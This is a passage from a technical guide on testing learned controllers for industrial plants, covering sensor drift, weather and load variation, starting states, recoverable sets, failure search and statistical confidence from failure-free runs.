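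When two sensors measure the same quantity, subtracting one reading from the other removes the true value and leaves the difference between their biases. A large difference shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. At one cooling plant with a learned controller, engineers compared a chiller's outlet temperature with the temperature in the common pipe when only that chiller was running. The two should then be equal, but the readings can differ slightly because the sensors are in different places.

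Comparing two sensors of the same type may reveal drift too late. Ohmura and colleagues considered a tolerance of 0.1 pH. Three pairs of identical sensors first differed by that much after 79, 127 and 309 days, and by then the individual sensors had already drifted further than the tolerance. Comparing two different types worked better. If one type drifts three times as fast as the other, the faster one's bias is 1.5 times the difference between their readings. This holds only while the ratio of their drift rates stays constant, which it would not have done for the sensors whose drift reversed direction.

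**Voting.** With three thermometers, the control system can use the middle reading and ignore one faulty sensor. But if the liquid is at 94 °C and two thermometers have drifted to read 90 °C, the vote rejects the only correct reading. A companion paper, *Keeping track of pH sensors in biological wastewater treatment systems* (Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues, 2018), points out that voting identifies the faulty sensor only if one fails at a time. If all three drift low together, their readings still agree and the controller overheats the reactor.

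**Mass and energy balances** use other instruments to calculate what the reading should be. Suppose the cooling water removes 30 kilowatts, and the jacket transfers 1 kilowatt for each degree between the liquid and the water. The liquid must then be 30 °C hotter than the jacket. If the jacket is at 64 °C, the liquid is at 94 °C, even if all three thermometers read 90 °C. A 5% error in the measured heat shifts the result by 1.5 °C, so the balance cannot detect small drifts.

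Fouling causes a larger error. If it reduces the heat transfer coefficient by 20% and the liquid is at 90 °C, the jacket has to be at 52.5 °C to remove the same heat. A heat balance that assumes a clean jacket then gives a liquid temperature of 82.5 °C, so a correct thermometer appears to read 7.5 °C too high. Leaks cause similar errors in a mass balance.

**Model comparison.** A model can use everything known about the plant, but it can also attribute a real change to the wrong cause. *Monitoring a Complez Physical System using a Hybrid Dynamic Bayes Net* (2013) describes a monitor that estimated sensor biases along with the system's state. Because a bias could account for any mismatch, the monitor sometimes settled on the wrong state. The researchers multiplied each estimated bias by 0.97 at every step, so that it shrank unless the readings kept supporting it. This makes the monitor less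 likely to estimate a bias that doesn't exist, but also tends to make it underestimate a real one.

Engineers should test a drift detector for how much warning it gives before a violation and how often it raises false alarms. On the reactor, a detector that finds a bias of 2 °C does so after four months, leaving six months before the true temperature reaches the limit. The test should include real changes that move the valve the same way drift does.

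Hansen and colleagues doubt that detecting drift from data alone is worth the effort, because it needs regular reference measurements and careful logs, and a plant that has both may already be maintaining its sensors well enough. Reference measurements also reveal drift when all the sensors of a type drift together. How useful these checks are depends on the instruments. *A Methodology for Online Sensor Recalibration* reports that more than 90% of sensors in nuclear plants are still within specification after about 18 months, so most checks there only confirm that a sensor is good.

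Engineers can use a simulated drift test to work out how often to calibrate a sensor. The reactor has a margin of 5 °C. If disturbances take up 1 °C and calibration leaves an error of up to 0.5 °C, 3.5 °C remain for drift. At a drift of 0.5 °C a month, the sensor uses up that remainder in seven months. The controller should then pass only on the condition that the sensor is calibrated at least every seven months, and the maintenance schedule has to include that calibration.

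## Varying the weather, load and feedstock

A controller that keeps a reactor below 95 °C in March may let it overheat in July, when the cooling water is warmer and the plant may also be running at a higher rate or using a more reactive feed. A test has to vary these conditions and combine them as they occur on the plant.

### How weather reaches the process

Summer affects a water-cooled plant mainly by warming its cooling water, which then carries away less heat per litre. Cold weather increases heat loss from pipes, tanks and buildings, so a heating network has to deliver more heat. Rain enters a wastewater plant through the sewers, and sunlight heats greenhouses and buildings directly.

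For a building, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give a simple heat balance for one zone:

C · dT/dt = (T_outdoor − T)/R + Q_hvac + Q_internal + Q_sun.

C is the zone's heat capacity, and R is the resistance of its walls to heat flow. The last three terms are the heat from the heating or cooling system, from people and equipment, and from the sun. On a hot, sunny afternoon in a full building, every term except Q_hvac raises the temperature at the same time.

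### Disturbances that arrive together

The reactor shows why testing each disturbance alone is not enough. Suppose the jacket must normally be 30 °C cooler than the 90 °C liquid, and the cooling water enters at 15 °C and leaves at the jacket's temperature. The required water flow is proportional to the heat removed divided by the water's temperature rise.

| Condition | Jacket | Rise in water temperature | Flow needed |
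|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 °C | 45 °C | 1.00 × normal |
| Water at 25 °C | 60 °C | 35 °C | 1.29 × normal |
| 20% more reaction heat | 54 °C | 39 °C | 1.38 × normal |
| Both | 54 °C | 29 °C | 1.86 × normal |

If the valve can pass at most 1.7 times the normal flow, the reactor can handle warm water or a high load, but not both at once.

Drawing water temperature and load independently can make days with both warm water and high load far too rare in simulation. Suppose unusually warm water and unusually high load each occur on 5% of days. Independent draws would combine them on 0.25% of days, or about one day a year. If half of the warm days at the real plant also have a high load, the combination occurs on about nine days a year.

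The same weather often affects energy prices. A heatwave raises demand for air conditioning, which may make electricity expensive. A policy whose reward includes the price then has the strongest incentive to save on cooling when the plant needs it most. The simplest way to keep such links in the simulation is to take weather, load and prices from the same dates, in blocks of whole days or weeks.

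Feedstock often changes abruptly, when operators connect a new tank or delivery. A feed that is 10% more concentrated can release about 10% more heat at the same flow, and a flow meter would not detect the difference. Engineers can use delivery records and laboratory analyses to choose realistic sizes for these changes. Some of the simulated changes should occur mid-run, at high load and with warm cooling water.

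### Where test weather comes from

| Source | What it is | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year | representative months joined together from different recorded years | estimating average energy use | leaves out unusual months by design |
| Recorded years | measured weather, ideally with the plant's load from the same dates | realistic sequences and combinations | few extremes |
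| Extreme events | selected heatwaves, cold spells and storms | testing the limits | does not show how often violations will occur |
| Synthetic series | output of a weather or inflow generator | tests longer than the record | contains only the links its builders included |
| Warmer-climate series | recorded weather adjusted with climate projections | plants that will run for decades | a simple shift makes heatwaves hotter but keeps their old timing |

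The best basis for a constraint test is recorded years with extreme events added. A typical year, which many building simulations use, is a poor choice because it omits the unusual months, which are the most likely to cause violations.

### Keeping whole years out of training

A policy can do well in familiar weather because it has adapted to that particular record, so the test needs weather that was not used in training. Assigning days at random does not ensure this, for the same reason as in validating the simulator. If each day has a one-in-five chance of going into the test set, a five-day heatwave will be split between training and test about two times in three.

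Holding out whole years avoids most of this overlap. Engineers also need separate years for choosing between policies. If they train ten policies and keep the one that does best on the test years, its score on those years will be too optimistic. They should also leave the final test years out of the data they use to fit the simulator.

A supplier that wants to use one policy at many plants should hold out whole sites for testing, because a policy can come to depend on regularities in one site's weather, such as a sea breeze every afternoon.

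### The dry, rain and storm files

The standard wastewater benchmark comes with three 14-day inflow files. According to the official description, *Benchmark Simulation Model no. 1 (BSM1)*, the dry file contains only ordinary inflow. The rain file has one dry week followed by a week with a long period of rain, and the storm file has two storms in its second week. Rain and storms both dilute dissolved pollutants, but storms also flush solids out of the sewers.

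Before each test, the simulated plant runs for 100 days on constant inflow and then through the dry-weather file. Only the last seven days of the test file count. Over those days, the flow-weighted average of ammonium nitrogen in the treated water should stay below 4 g/m³, and that of total nitrogen below 18 g/m³. Users must also report the percentage of time above each limit and the number of upward crossings. Both are necessary because a ten-hour violation is only one crossing but takes up 6% of the week.

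Researchers have tested several learned controllers on these files. In *Optimizing Control of Wastewater Treatment Plant With Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that controlled the aeration of three tanks used less energy and lowered the overall cost index in a test with four weather scenarios. *Efficient Economic Model Predictive Control of Water Treatment Process* (2024) gives separate results for each file. These are the scores of its reinforcement-learning policy, in millions, with lower values better:

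| | Dry | Rain | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution index | 6.3 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Operating cost index | 23.7 | 19.8 | 25.4 |
| Total (pollution + 0.3 × operating cost) | 13.5 | 13.3 | 14.4 |

The policy had its best total score in rainy weather, but its pollution index was 16% higher then than in dry weather. Lower operating costs hid this increase in the total. The scores also don't show whether the water met its limits.

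The same study compared two versions of a predictive controller built on a learned model, one using data from all three kinds of weather and the other using dry-weather data only. The total cost of the dry-only version was 12% higher in rain and 9% higher in storms. It was also 7% higher in dry weather, so unfamiliar weather explains only part of the difference. The all-weather version had learned from simulations with the same three weather conditions, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform in a new storm.

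One week per file is too short for sensor drift and for slow processes such as sludge removal. *BSM2* (Gernaey, Rosén and Jeppsson, 2005) describes a generator that produces six months of inflow for the plant to settle, followed by a year for the test. It starts with 12,000 m³ a day from households, 2,500 from industry and 4,800 from groundwater leaking into the sewers. It then adds daily cycles, lower flows at weekends, a peak on Friday afternoons when factories clean their equipment, and three holiday weeks.

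Some of the simulated rain runs straight into the sewers, and some soaks into the soil and later raises the groundwater flow. Both effects come from the same rain, so they stay correlated. Users can also replace the simulated rain with local records.

The generator includes water temperature, which the three original files lack. Without it, a test cannot reproduce a spring thaw, when meltwater increases the flow and slows the bacteria by cooling them.

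### One day of weather or six springs

In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (July 2026), Van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues simulated a tomato greenhouse whose air was supposed to stay between 10 and 25 °C and at no more than 90% humidity. They trained a "specialist" policy on the weather of a single day, 1 June 2023, and a "generalist" on spring days from 2013 to 2018.

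The researchers tested the specialist on the day it had trained on and the generalist on 25 days from five years it had not trained on, so the study does not show how much the broader training helped. Because the 25 days include the specialist's training day, 1 June 2023, the researchers could compare the two policies directly on that day. Running the specialist on the other 24 days would show how well a policy fitted to one day copes with different weather.

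The researchers compared the generalist with a combined controller, which optimises a plan for the next hour and applies either that plan or the policy's own, whichever is better. On average over the 25 days, the combined controller earned the same revenue but spent 27% less on heating and 12% less on electricity for lighting. Its penalty for humidity violations was 48% lower, so the generalist could have avoided nearly half of its penalty with the same equipment.

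Overheating, by contrast, happened because the greenhouse has no active cooling, so no controller could cool it enough on hot, sunny days. Running a strong reference controller through the same weather can help engineers tell whether the policy is poor or the plant lacks capacity.

The test weather was fairly mild. All 25 days fell between 31 March and 1 June, and each run lasted one day, so the test included neither winter nor a long heatwave. For four of the five test years, the researchers interpolated hourly measurements to five-minute steps, which smooths out the effects of passing clouds.

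### Forecast error

Van Laatum and colleagues call their results an upper bound. Their controllers received the exact state of the greenhouse, and the generalist and the combined controller also received the actual weather for the next hour instead of a forecast. Liu and colleagues gave their lettuce controller the actual weather for the next six hours.

The most realistic test uses archived forecasts, the ones a weather service issued on the test dates. If there are none, engineers can add a correlated error to the actual weather, as in the sensor tests, but one that grows with the number of hours ahead, h:

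forecast_h = actual_h + e_h, with e_h = 0.9 · e_{h−1} + 0.5 · w_h and e₀ = 0,

where w_h is again a standard normal draw. For temperature in °C, this gives a standard deviation of 0.5 °C one hour ahead, 1.0 °C after six hours and 1.1 °C after a day. Rain also needs errors in timing, for example a storm that arrives two hours early. The simulated plant always receives the actual weather, and only the policy's forecast contains the error.

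Engineers should run the same policy with perfect forecasts, with realistic ones, and with a forecast that the current weather will continue. If constraint violations appear only in the last two cases, the policy depends on more accurate forecasts than the plant will have.

### Changing occupancy and temperature targets

In buildings, the load depends on people as well as weather. In *Deep reinforcement learning to optimise indoor temperature control and heating energy consumption*, Brandi, Piscitelli and colleagues (2020) tested a learned controller that set the temperature of the water supplied to the heating system in a simulated office building. They used four scenarios with changes in weather, occupancy and the required indoor temperature. With well-chosen inputs, the learned controller used 5 to 12% less heating energy than a conventional one and controlled the indoor temperature better.

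The savings were in this range whether the policy stayed fixed after training or kept learning, but with poorly chosen inputs it had to keep learning to perform well. For example, a policy that receives only the room temperature cannot detect that the target has changed from 21 to 19 °C, whereas one that receives the difference between the room temperature and the target can respond at once.

In *Online Implementation of a Soft Actor-Critic Agent to Enhance Indoor Temperature Control*, Coraci, Brandi and colleagues (2023) also changed properties of the building's walls, windows and roof. On average over all scenarios, a policy that kept learning had 48% less cumulative temperature violation than a fixed one and 75% less than the conventional controller, but used slightly more energy. These results make continued learning attractive, but a policy that keeps learning in service is no longer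 the one that engineers tested. The average could also hide a scenario in which learning made the violations worse.

### Reporting results by condition

A yearly mean hides rare weather in the same way. Suppose the reactor's controller is above its limit for 0.1% of a simulated year, or 8.8 hours. That looks harmless until the engineer sorts the days by their highest outdoor temperature:

| Highest temperature of the day | Days | Hours in violation | Share of time |
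|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 °C | 146 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 to 27 °C | 191 | 0 | 0% |
| 27 to 33 °C | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| Above 33 °C | 5 | 8.8 | 7.3% |

The five hottest days all fell in one heatwave, during which the reactor was too hot for an average of 1 hour and 45 minutes a day.

The yearly figure also depends on which year the engineers chose. If p_c is the share of the year with condition c, and r_c is the violation rate under that condition, then

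yearly rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

The same controller would have a rate of about 0.3% in a summer with three such heatwaves and zero in a cool summer. The rates by condition are therefore more useful for a plant in a different climate, or for the same plant in a later year.

Engineers should choose the groups of test conditions before they run the tests, and include combinations such as hot weather at full load. For each group, they should report the depth of violations, the longest duration of a violation, and the number of separate weather events, counting a five-day heatwave as one event.

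### Weather outside the record

An event with a 2% chance of occurring in any year has an 82% chance of being absent from a ten-year record (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Trials on real equipment can also miss rare events. A learned controller ran a distillation column at an ENEOS chemical plant through a year of 40 °C seasonal swings, but that trial covered only one summer.

Engineers can simulate different weather, but the simulated equipment may not respond as the real equipment would. A cooling tower works by evaporation, so it cools less well in humid heat, and a model fitted to dry summers may miss this. The simulator may also omit faults caused by weather, such as fans tripping when their motors overheat or water freezing in an instrument line. A storm can raise the inflow to a wastewater plant and cut the power to its pumps at the same time.

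Simulators learned from plant records are especially uncertain when testers vary the weather, load or feedstock. Simethy and colleagues warn that their wastewater model does not explicitly represent seasonal changes in the process, and that its responses to hypothetical changes are learned associations that may not reflect cause and effect. Such a model may simulate a hotter summer by extending a pattern from milder ones.

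Making the simulated weather worse until the controller fails is still useful. Suppose the reactor stays within its limits at full load with cooling water up to 27 °C, and first violates one at 28 °C. If the plant's records contain no cooling-water temperatures above 24 °C, the simulator's predictions between 24 and 27 °C are extrapolations. Engineers should then approve the controller only up to 24 °C, and operators should reduce the load or switch to the conventional controller when the water gets warmer.

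## Starting from different plant states

Many simulated tests begin every run from the same state, such as a reactor at a steady 90 °C. In a real plant, a learned controller may have to take over while the reactor is warming up, recovering from a trip or close to its limit. If training never included such states, it could not have corrected the controller's mistakes in them.

### The first minutes after a takeover

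When a policy takes over, the plant is still responding to the previous controller. Suppose the PID controller has just slightly closed the cooling valve, and the liquid takes two minutes to respond. The policy receives a normal reading of 90 °C, although the liquid is about to warm. A policy with memory could allow for this, but only if the software gives it the valve's real history. If the software fills the missing history with zeros, the policy acts as if the valve had been shut.

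The valve can also jump when control switches to the policy. At the same reading, the PID controller might hold the valve at 45% while the policy would choose 62%. Switching would then move it 17 percentage points in one action, more than the 10 that the reactor's constraint list allows. One remedy is a controller that calculates changes to the valve position, so that it starts from wherever the valve is. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) describes smooth switches between two controllers of this kind, both in steady operation and during a transient.

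A smooth switch does not guarantee stable control afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) points out that switching between two controllers can destabilise a plant that either one would keep stable on its own. The test should therefore include several switches in quick succession.

Start-ups are risky even with conventional control. A *Safety Digest* from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, cites a 1990s estimate that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. In 2008, a runaway reaction killed two workers at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia during a restart after a control system upgrade. The CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart. Simulated start-ups should therefore include badly calibrated sensors.

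### Choosing the starts

| Type of start | How to create it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the operating range | draw a temperature and load, then run the conventional controller for a few minutes | drawing every variable independently |
| State from plant records | copy the readings at a chosen time and estimate the rest | choosing times at random, which gives mostly steady operation |
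| State near a limit | combine high temperatures with different rates of rise | counting states that no controller could rescue as failures |
| Start-up, shutdown or grade change | follow the plant's written procedure up to the handover | testing only one version of the procedure |
| Return from the fallback controller | save the full simulated state when the fallback would hand back control | resetting the valve and jacket to normal |

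Drawing each starting value independently can produce impossible states, such as a jacket at 20 °C when the cooling valve has been shut for an hour. Running the simulation under the conventional controller for a few minutes removes most of these contradictions. States taken from plant records are real but incomplete. The reactor's records, for example, may not include the concentration of unreacted feed, which determines how much more heat the reaction will release. Engineers should try several plausible values for this concentration.

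If 99% of the records are within 1 °C of the target, 100 starting states picked at random will include about one outside that range. It is better to pick equal numbers from several temperature bands and correct for this when estimating how often violations will occur.

Simulated tests need to include more than one kind of restart. AIChE's *Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024), a safety bulletin for plant workers, warns that valves and equipment may be in different positions after an emergency shutdown than after a normal one. CSB also notes that operators run many automatic systems by hand during start-up, so a policy may take over from a person whose last actions followed no fixed rule.

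Testers can easily overlook the plant's state when a fallback controller hands back control. Suppose the fallback opens the cooling valve fully at 95 °C and hands back control at 92 °C. The jacket is then very cold and the liquid is cooling quickly. A policy that receives only the latest temperature responds as if the liquid were 2 °C too warm and continues cooling. The reaction slows, unreacted feed builds up, and the reactor can overheat when the liquid warms again. A test that starts at 92 °C with a normal jacket temperature would miss this problem.

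Unseen starting states can still come from the same range as those used in training. Brandner and Lucia drew the 50 unseen starts in their recipe study with a different random seed from the one used in training. Testing on these starts shows whether a policy has just memorised its training starts, but not how well it performs outside their range.

### Giving every controller the same starts

In a *paired* test, each controller faces the same starts, with the same noise, weather and load. Otherwise one controller may do better only because it had easier starts. Let σ_A and σ_B be the standard deviations of the two controllers' peak temperatures across starts, and let ρ be the correlation between their peaks from the same start. With n pairs, the standard error of the average difference is

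√((σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ · σ_A · σ_B) / n).

Suppose both standard deviations are 1.5 °C and ρ is 0.9, because a difficult start is difficult for both controllers. With 50 pairs of runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.09 °C. With separate random starts, ρ is zero and the standard error is 0.30 °C. Each controller would then need 500 runs for the same precision.

The noise and the weather should each have their own random-number generator. If a policy that makes random choices shares a generator with the noise, its choices change the noise in the rest of the run, and the runs are no longer properly paired.

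Paired results also show which starts defeat every controller. These may be starts from which no controller could have succeeded.

### Starts that no controller can rescue

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some sequence of allowed actions can still avoid a violation:

R = {x₀ : some allowed actions u₀, u₁, … keep x₀, x₁, x₂, … within the limits}.

The state x₀ has to include the pending effects of earlier actions. The set also depends on the conditions and is smaller when the cooling water is warm.

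Suppose the liquid in the invented reactor is at 94 °C and warming by 1 °C a minute, and cooling takes two minutes to work. The liquid will reach 95 °C after one minute and 96 °C after two, before the new controller's actions can have any effect, so no controller can keep it within the 95 °C limit from this start.

The temperature will also go somewhat above 96 °C, because cooling does not stop the rise at once. Let T be the starting temperature, r the rate of rise, τ the delay, and b the amount by which full cooling reduces the rate each minute. If the rate stays constant during the delay, the lowest possible peak is

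T + r · τ + r²/(2b).

With a b of 0.5 °C per minute, the reactor peaks at 94 + 2 + 1 = 97 °C. The same formula gives the highest temperature from which a controller can still hold the limit:

| Rate of rise | Highest recoverable temperature |
|---|---|
| 0.5 °C a minute | 93.75 °C |
| 1.0 °C a minute | 92.00 °C |
| 1.5 °C a minute | 89.75 °C |

If the temperature is rising by 1.5 °C a minute, even a reactor at its 90 °C target can no longer be brought under control. In a real reactor the rise would probably accelerate during the delay, so the highest temperatures from which it could recover would be even lower.

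Exceeding the 95 °C limit from a start at 94 °C is therefore not evidence of a poor policy, but it does show a problem with the alarm and the handover rule. An alarm at 94 °C comes too late when the temperature is rising by 1 °C a minute. The alarm should depend on the rate of rise as well as the temperature, and the handover rule should not give the policy control when the plant is already this hot and heating this fast. This start can still test whether the policy keeps the plant below the 100 °C trip point, because full cooling would limit the peak to 97 °C.

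This excuse applies only to the start of a run. If a policy starts with the reactor steady at 90 °C and its own actions bring the reactor to 94 °C and rising, the violation counts against the policy.

To check whether the reactor can stay below its upper temperature limit from a given starting state, engineers can apply full cooling as fast as the valve limits allow. For this check, plants with several interacting limits need an optimiser or a predictive controller with an exact copy of the simulator. If the reference controller avoids a violation, the starting state is recoverable, but if it fails, a better sequence of actions may still exist.

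A reference controller that plans only one step ahead is particularly unreliable for this purpose. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) simulated a corridor robot that had to turn before it could push away from a wall. One type of policy still broke the limits in 26% of runs with a safety filter that looked one step ahead.

Engineers should report the results from unrecoverable starting states separately. Including them in the violation rate makes every controller look worse, but leaving them out hides how often the plant could get into such a state.

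### Start-up and grade changes in a polymer reactor

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* covers three transitions on a simulated polymer reactor. In the start-up, the polymer concentration must rise from 0 to 100 kg/m³ at 350 K. The grade change down moves the reactor to 90 kg/m³ at 355 K, and the grade change up returns it to the original settings. The reaction runs away at about 365 K, only 10 to 15 K above the targets.

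The researchers trained policies on simulated records from 100 conventional controllers for each transition, some well tuned and some poorly tuned. They used behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and implicit Q-learning, which favours the actions that led to better results. Each policy then controlled the reactor in 100 runs of 100 hours. On the scale below, 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 is the best.

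| Average score | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

Behaviour cloning did well on one grade change and very badly on its reverse, so engineers should test both directions. On the reverse change, it kept the reactor stable but approached the concentration target slowly and performed worse near the targets. The researchers list lasting offsets from the target among the weaknesses of policies trained only on recorded data.

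Their remedy adjusts each action before it reaches the plant. A second network predicts a cost ĉ, the combined distance from the two targets, for the current state s and proposed action a. The software then moves the action a small step in the direction that lowers the prediction:

corrected action = a − η · ∂ĉ(s, a)/∂a,

where η sets the size of the step. The network is convex in the action, which means that its predicted cost has no false minima where the correction could get stuck. An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately but gave less consistent control.

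The correction greatly improved behaviour cloning but caused some overshoot. For implicit Q-learning, it slightly lowered the average start-up score but raised the worst from 72.7 to 81.1, which is worthwhile if bad runs are dangerous. The cost function measures distance from the targets, not from runaway, so the correction does not enforce a temperature limit.

The study specifies only one starting state for each transition, so its 100 runs mainly test how the policies cope with sensor noise, not with a reactor that starts 5 K too cold or with initiator (the chemical that sets off the reaction) left over from an earlier batch.

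*HOFLON*, a follow-up by Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), has a similar limitation. Its controller chooses actions with a high predicted value and penalises combinations of state and action that are unlike the records. On average, it beat the best recorded run in the reactor start-up and in a grade change on a simulated paper machine. But the test starts came from the same distribution as the training data. From a very unfamiliar start, every available action may be unlike the records, in which case the penalty does little to help the controller choose between them.

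### New starts in a penicillin process

In *Robust Predictable Control (RPC) for Optimizing Fed-Batch Penicillin Production*, Simethy, Bauer and colleagues tested a policy from different starting conditions in a simulated fermenter. A fixed recipe runs the first 70 hours of each batch, then the policy takes over for 160 hours and adjusts six inputs, including the flows of sugar and air. The researchers trained the policy from one set of initial conditions without disturbances, and tested it with 26 other initial concentrations of phenylacetic acid, an ingredient to which the process is very sensitive.

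All 26 batches produced more than the required 2,000 kg of penicillin, but the yields varied widely. From one of the new starting states, the policy broke the viscosity limit and the simulation ended the batch early.

The policy was trained to act every hour. When the researchers let it act only every two hours, without retraining, it completed the same batch without a violation, and yields across the 26 starts became more consistent. They suggest that the hourly policy acted before the effects of its earlier actions were visible. The longer interval also delayed when the vessel was emptied, so the improvement may not come from better decisions alone. The two-hour version should be tested on a new set of starts, since its advantage was found on these 26.

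With hourly actions, the policy also completed a batch with several process faults active at once, without breaking any limits. One unfamiliar starting state was therefore harder for it than all those faults together, so a policy that passes a fault test still needs to be tested from different starting states.

### When the software changes the starts

Choosing good starting states is useless if the simulator doesn't use them. Kushwaha and Biron found that in the drone tasks of Safe-Control-Gym, a common suite of simulated control tasks, the software silently used its own default start ranges instead of the ones users had configured. About a third of runs in the two-dimensional version and two thirds in the three-dimensional version began outside the limit on the drone's angle.

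The fault had affected an earlier version of Kushwaha and Biron's own paper, which reported a 96.8% reduction in violations on a drone task. They had measured this with the faulty starts and a flight path that itself exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. They withdrew the claim, corrected the starts and the path, and repeated every experiment. After these corrections, their controller never broke the limits its filter protected on the three-dimensional version of the task, but it broke other limits on 12.6% of steps.

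The step ledger that Gou and Lu proposed would not catch this fault because it lies inside the simulator, so engineers also have to compare the log with the configuration file. In every run, the software should save the full state before the first action. A separate program should check that state against the intended range and apply the constraint checks to it, since a controller cannot be responsible for a violation that exists before it acts.

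A fault in the other direction is harder to notice. If the software replaced difficult starts near 94 °C with its default of 90 °C, the controller would pass easily and nobody would have reason to look for a fault. Before the main test, engineers should configure a single unusual start, such as 93.7 °C with the valve at 31%, and confirm that the first line of the log contains exactly those values.

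## Choosing the runs and deciding whether the controller passes

Engineers can vary sensor noise, drift, weather, load and starting state. Five levels of each make 3,125 combinations, and three more factors at five levels would raise the number to 390,625. Engineers have to decide which combinations to run, how many runs they need, and how many may fail. A run fails if the controller breaks any limit on the constraint list by more than that limit's allowance.

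### Grids and random samples

A grid covers every combination of the chosen levels, including extremes such as the warmest cooling water at full load, where many controllers fail. But it tests only five values of each factor. Suppose a learned controller makes the reactor oscillate only when the load and the noise level each fall within a band covering 3.2% of that factor's range. This region contains 0.1% of the cases. The grid has only 25 combinations of load and noise, each repeated 125 times with different values of the other factors. If the region lies away from the extremes, the chance that any grid point falls inside it is about 1.6%.

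In a random sample, every run has new values for all five factors, so 3,125 runs test 3,125 combinations of load and noise. The chance that at least one falls in the region is 96%. With 1,000 runs, that chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

Random runs also let engineers estimate how often the controller will fail, as long as they draw the runs from the stress distribution, including its links between weather and load. A grid gives the rarest heatwave the same weight as an ordinary day, so the share of grid runs that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate. A sensible plan is to run the extreme combinations deliberately and use random runs for everything else.

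### Searching for failures

Most random runs of a good controller end without a failure, so testers can instead use a search, which chooses the conditions for the next run based on the results so far. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

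To guide the search, engineers need a number for how close each run came to failing. For the reactor's operating limit, it could be

margin = the smallest value of (95 °C − T_k) during the run.

If the limit is 95 °C, a run that peaks at 94.6 °C has a margin of only 0.4 °C, so the search next tries similar but slightly harsher conditions. A pass/fail result alone would not show how close the run came to failing. When there are several limits, engineers should divide each margin by a typical size for that variable. Otherwise, Corso and colleagues warn, variables with large values can dominate.

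A search for the smallest margin tends to produce far-fetched failures, such as three sensor faults at once in a record heatwave. One remedy in the survey is to minimise

margin(x) − λ · p(x),

where p(x) is the probability density of the conditions x and λ sets how strongly the search prefers likely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) looks for the most likely path to a failure. It also has a differential version, which looks for cases where the tested system fails and a baseline does not. On the reactor, this version could find the days on which the learned controller overheats the liquid and the old PID controller would not.

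Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how many runs a search can save. They tested policies that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing, and recorded only whether each run failed. They trained a network to predict which starting conditions would cause a failure, using training records that included earlier, weaker versions of each policy. Their search drew many random starting conditions but ran only the one with the highest predicted risk.

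| Runs needed to find one failure (median of five policies) | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided search | 5 | 33 |

Training the humanoid policy took fewer than 300,000 runs, but random testing would have needed more than 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

The method works only if the final policy fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. The researchers also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. Finding failures this way often took much less testing than random testing did, but it found none for one humanoid policy, because that policy had learned to handle those starting conditions while still failing from others.

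Searches also tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods cover only a limited part of the failure space. Newer methods, such as the one in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), use a generative model to draw many different samples from the conditions where failures are concentrated. Engineers using a simpler search can restart it from several places and exclude each failure region once they understand it.

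The share of searched runs that fail is far higher than the failure rate on the plant, because the search seeks out trouble. Engineers can correct for this if they know how likely each condition was to enter the test. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability under the stress distribution / probability in the test.

For example, hot weather at full load makes up 1% of the reactor's stress distribution, but the engineers use it in half of 1,000 runs. Each hot run has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If 30 of the hot runs fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.06%, instead of the raw 3%. One failure among the other runs would raise the estimate to 0.26%, so the estimate is very sensitive to failures in the conditions that the search undersampled.

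Uesato and colleagues used such weights to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability. This took 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 random ones. If a search finds no failures, there is nothing to weight. Finding none is encouraging, but engineers need random runs to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

### How much zero failures prove

Let p be the probability that a random run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want the largest p that could still plausibly produce a perfect result. At 95% confidence, that is the p for which a perfect result has a 5% chance:

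(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the same derivation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without failure, 95% confidence | Runs without failure, 99% confidence | Time between failures at this rate, if a run is one day |
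|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2.7 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 27 years |

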